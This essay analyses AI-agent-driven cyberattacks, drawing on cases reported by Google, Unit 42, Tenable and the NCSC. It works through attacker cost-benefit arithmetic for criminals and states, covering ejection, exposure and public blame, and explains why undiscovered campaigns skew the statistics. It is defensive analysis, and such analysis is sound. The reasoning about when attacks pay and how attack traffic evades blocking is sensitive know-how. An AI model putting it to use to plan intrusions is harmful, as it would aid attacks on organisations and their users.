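Speed protected the attacker in the credential theft. The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud network, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign against others from there, all in under six hours. Hugging Face, by comparison, took about two and a half days to cut off its intruders. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as expecting criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

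The attack traffic came from the hijacked organisation's legitimate addresses, and the agents switched between them automatically. Blocking one address would have cut off an innocent company without stopping the attack. A warning may still help after credentials are stolen, because their owners may have time to change them before the attacker uses them.

Discovery alone doesn't necessarily stop such an operation. Google also found an exposed server where an attacker was collecting passwords and keys. Soon afterwards, the attacker turned the server into a working dashboard for managing more than 23,800 of these credentials.

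The UK incidents provide the least information about success rates because there is no count of failed attacks. The attackers used weak passwords and other long-standing weaknesses rather than new flaws. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the NCSC said attackers could now work more quickly and persistently at low cost, using cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Attackers who run open models themselves avoid the kind of shared failure that interrupted the espionage campaign.

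### What different attackers stand to lose

Having many targets limits an attacker's losses only if most ejections cost little. In the earlier example, an action lost $10 on average when each ejection destroyed a $20,000 exploit. If only one ejection in 20 exposes the exploit, the same action gains $940 on average.

An anonymous criminal may have little to lose, but may also gain little from each victim. Suppose a victim is worth $5,000, with the same 1% chance of success, 5% chance of ejection and $10 cost per action. The attack is profitable only if an ejection costs less than $800 on average. A new address or a resold model account costs well under that, but an expensive zero-day costs more. This may be one reason so many of these campaigns rely on weak passwords.

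Some criminals intend to reveal themselves after the theft. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attacker whose agents worked through a single company's network in under ten hours. Access controls stopped an attempt to plant backdoors in the company's infrastructure code, but the attacker had other ways to keep access. The attacker then negotiated with the victim and left an 80-page report on the company's security.

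Criminals can still lose their anonymity, which may matter far more to them than any exploit. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (Tenable, 2026) discusses a lone operator who worked manually to take data from three systems and run commands on 11 others. A misconfigured AI agent produced none of these successes but exposed the operator's credentials, target lists and session logs. Unit 42 placed the operator, with moderate confidence, in the Chinese city of Zhuhai.

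For a state, the largest loss may be public blame. In August 2026, the FBI, NSA and CNMF published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, a 36-page advisory. Suppose a break-in is worth $1 million to a state and public blame costs it $5 million. With the same chances of success and ejection, attacking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 4% of ejections lead to blame. Attacking more targets doesn't solve this problem, because each ejection gives investigators more evidence, and they may be able to connect the cases.

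AI tools could make those connections harder to draw. Tenable compared three unrelated attackers and found that they had very similar capabilities, which it attributes to their use of the same free tools. Taiwan's government confirmed in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems the month before, but did not publicly blame a state. However, Anthropic attributed the espionage operation in its report to China, even though that group also relied mainly on common open-source tools.

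An attacker that needs one particular network gains nothing from breaking into 19 others, so its chance of success stays at 17% even if being ejected has no other consequences. It can, however, look for several routes into the same organisation. If it has a 17% chance of breaking into each of ten suppliers, and half of such break-ins lead on to the target, it has a 58% chance of reaching the target through at least one of them. This assumes that the suppliers don't warn one another.

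The attack on Taiwan shows how many openings a single chosen target can have. Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems and compromised 85 accounts in 12 waves over four days. They guessed passwords based on employee identifiers, so a wrong guess for one employee still left many others to try. But accounts at one organisation often share a login system and a security team, so a failed attempt on one is much more likely to affect attempts on the others than it would be among unrelated companies.

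### Campaigns that nobody discovers

These campaigns were often discovered because the attackers were careless. The firewall attacker and the operator of an automated system that Google described in November 2026 were both found through exposed servers. The automated system compared web applications before and after a patch, wrote exploits and launched them without human involvement. Cisco Talos found a list of about 170,000 web addresses in another attacker's open directory, along with evidence of affected servers in five countries. More careful attackers may have run similar campaigns without being discovered.

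Large campaigns are also easier to discover. If each victim has a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation, investigators will almost certainly discover a campaign with 600 victims, but have only about a 5% chance of discovering one with five. Campaigns that fail completely may attract no attention. Reported cases therefore can't show how often such attacks succeed or how many go unnoticed.

The NCSC's figures suggest that many attacks go unreported. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, while its warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. Some of these suspected compromises were probably false alarms, and the warnings cover all kinds of attack, not only those that used AI.
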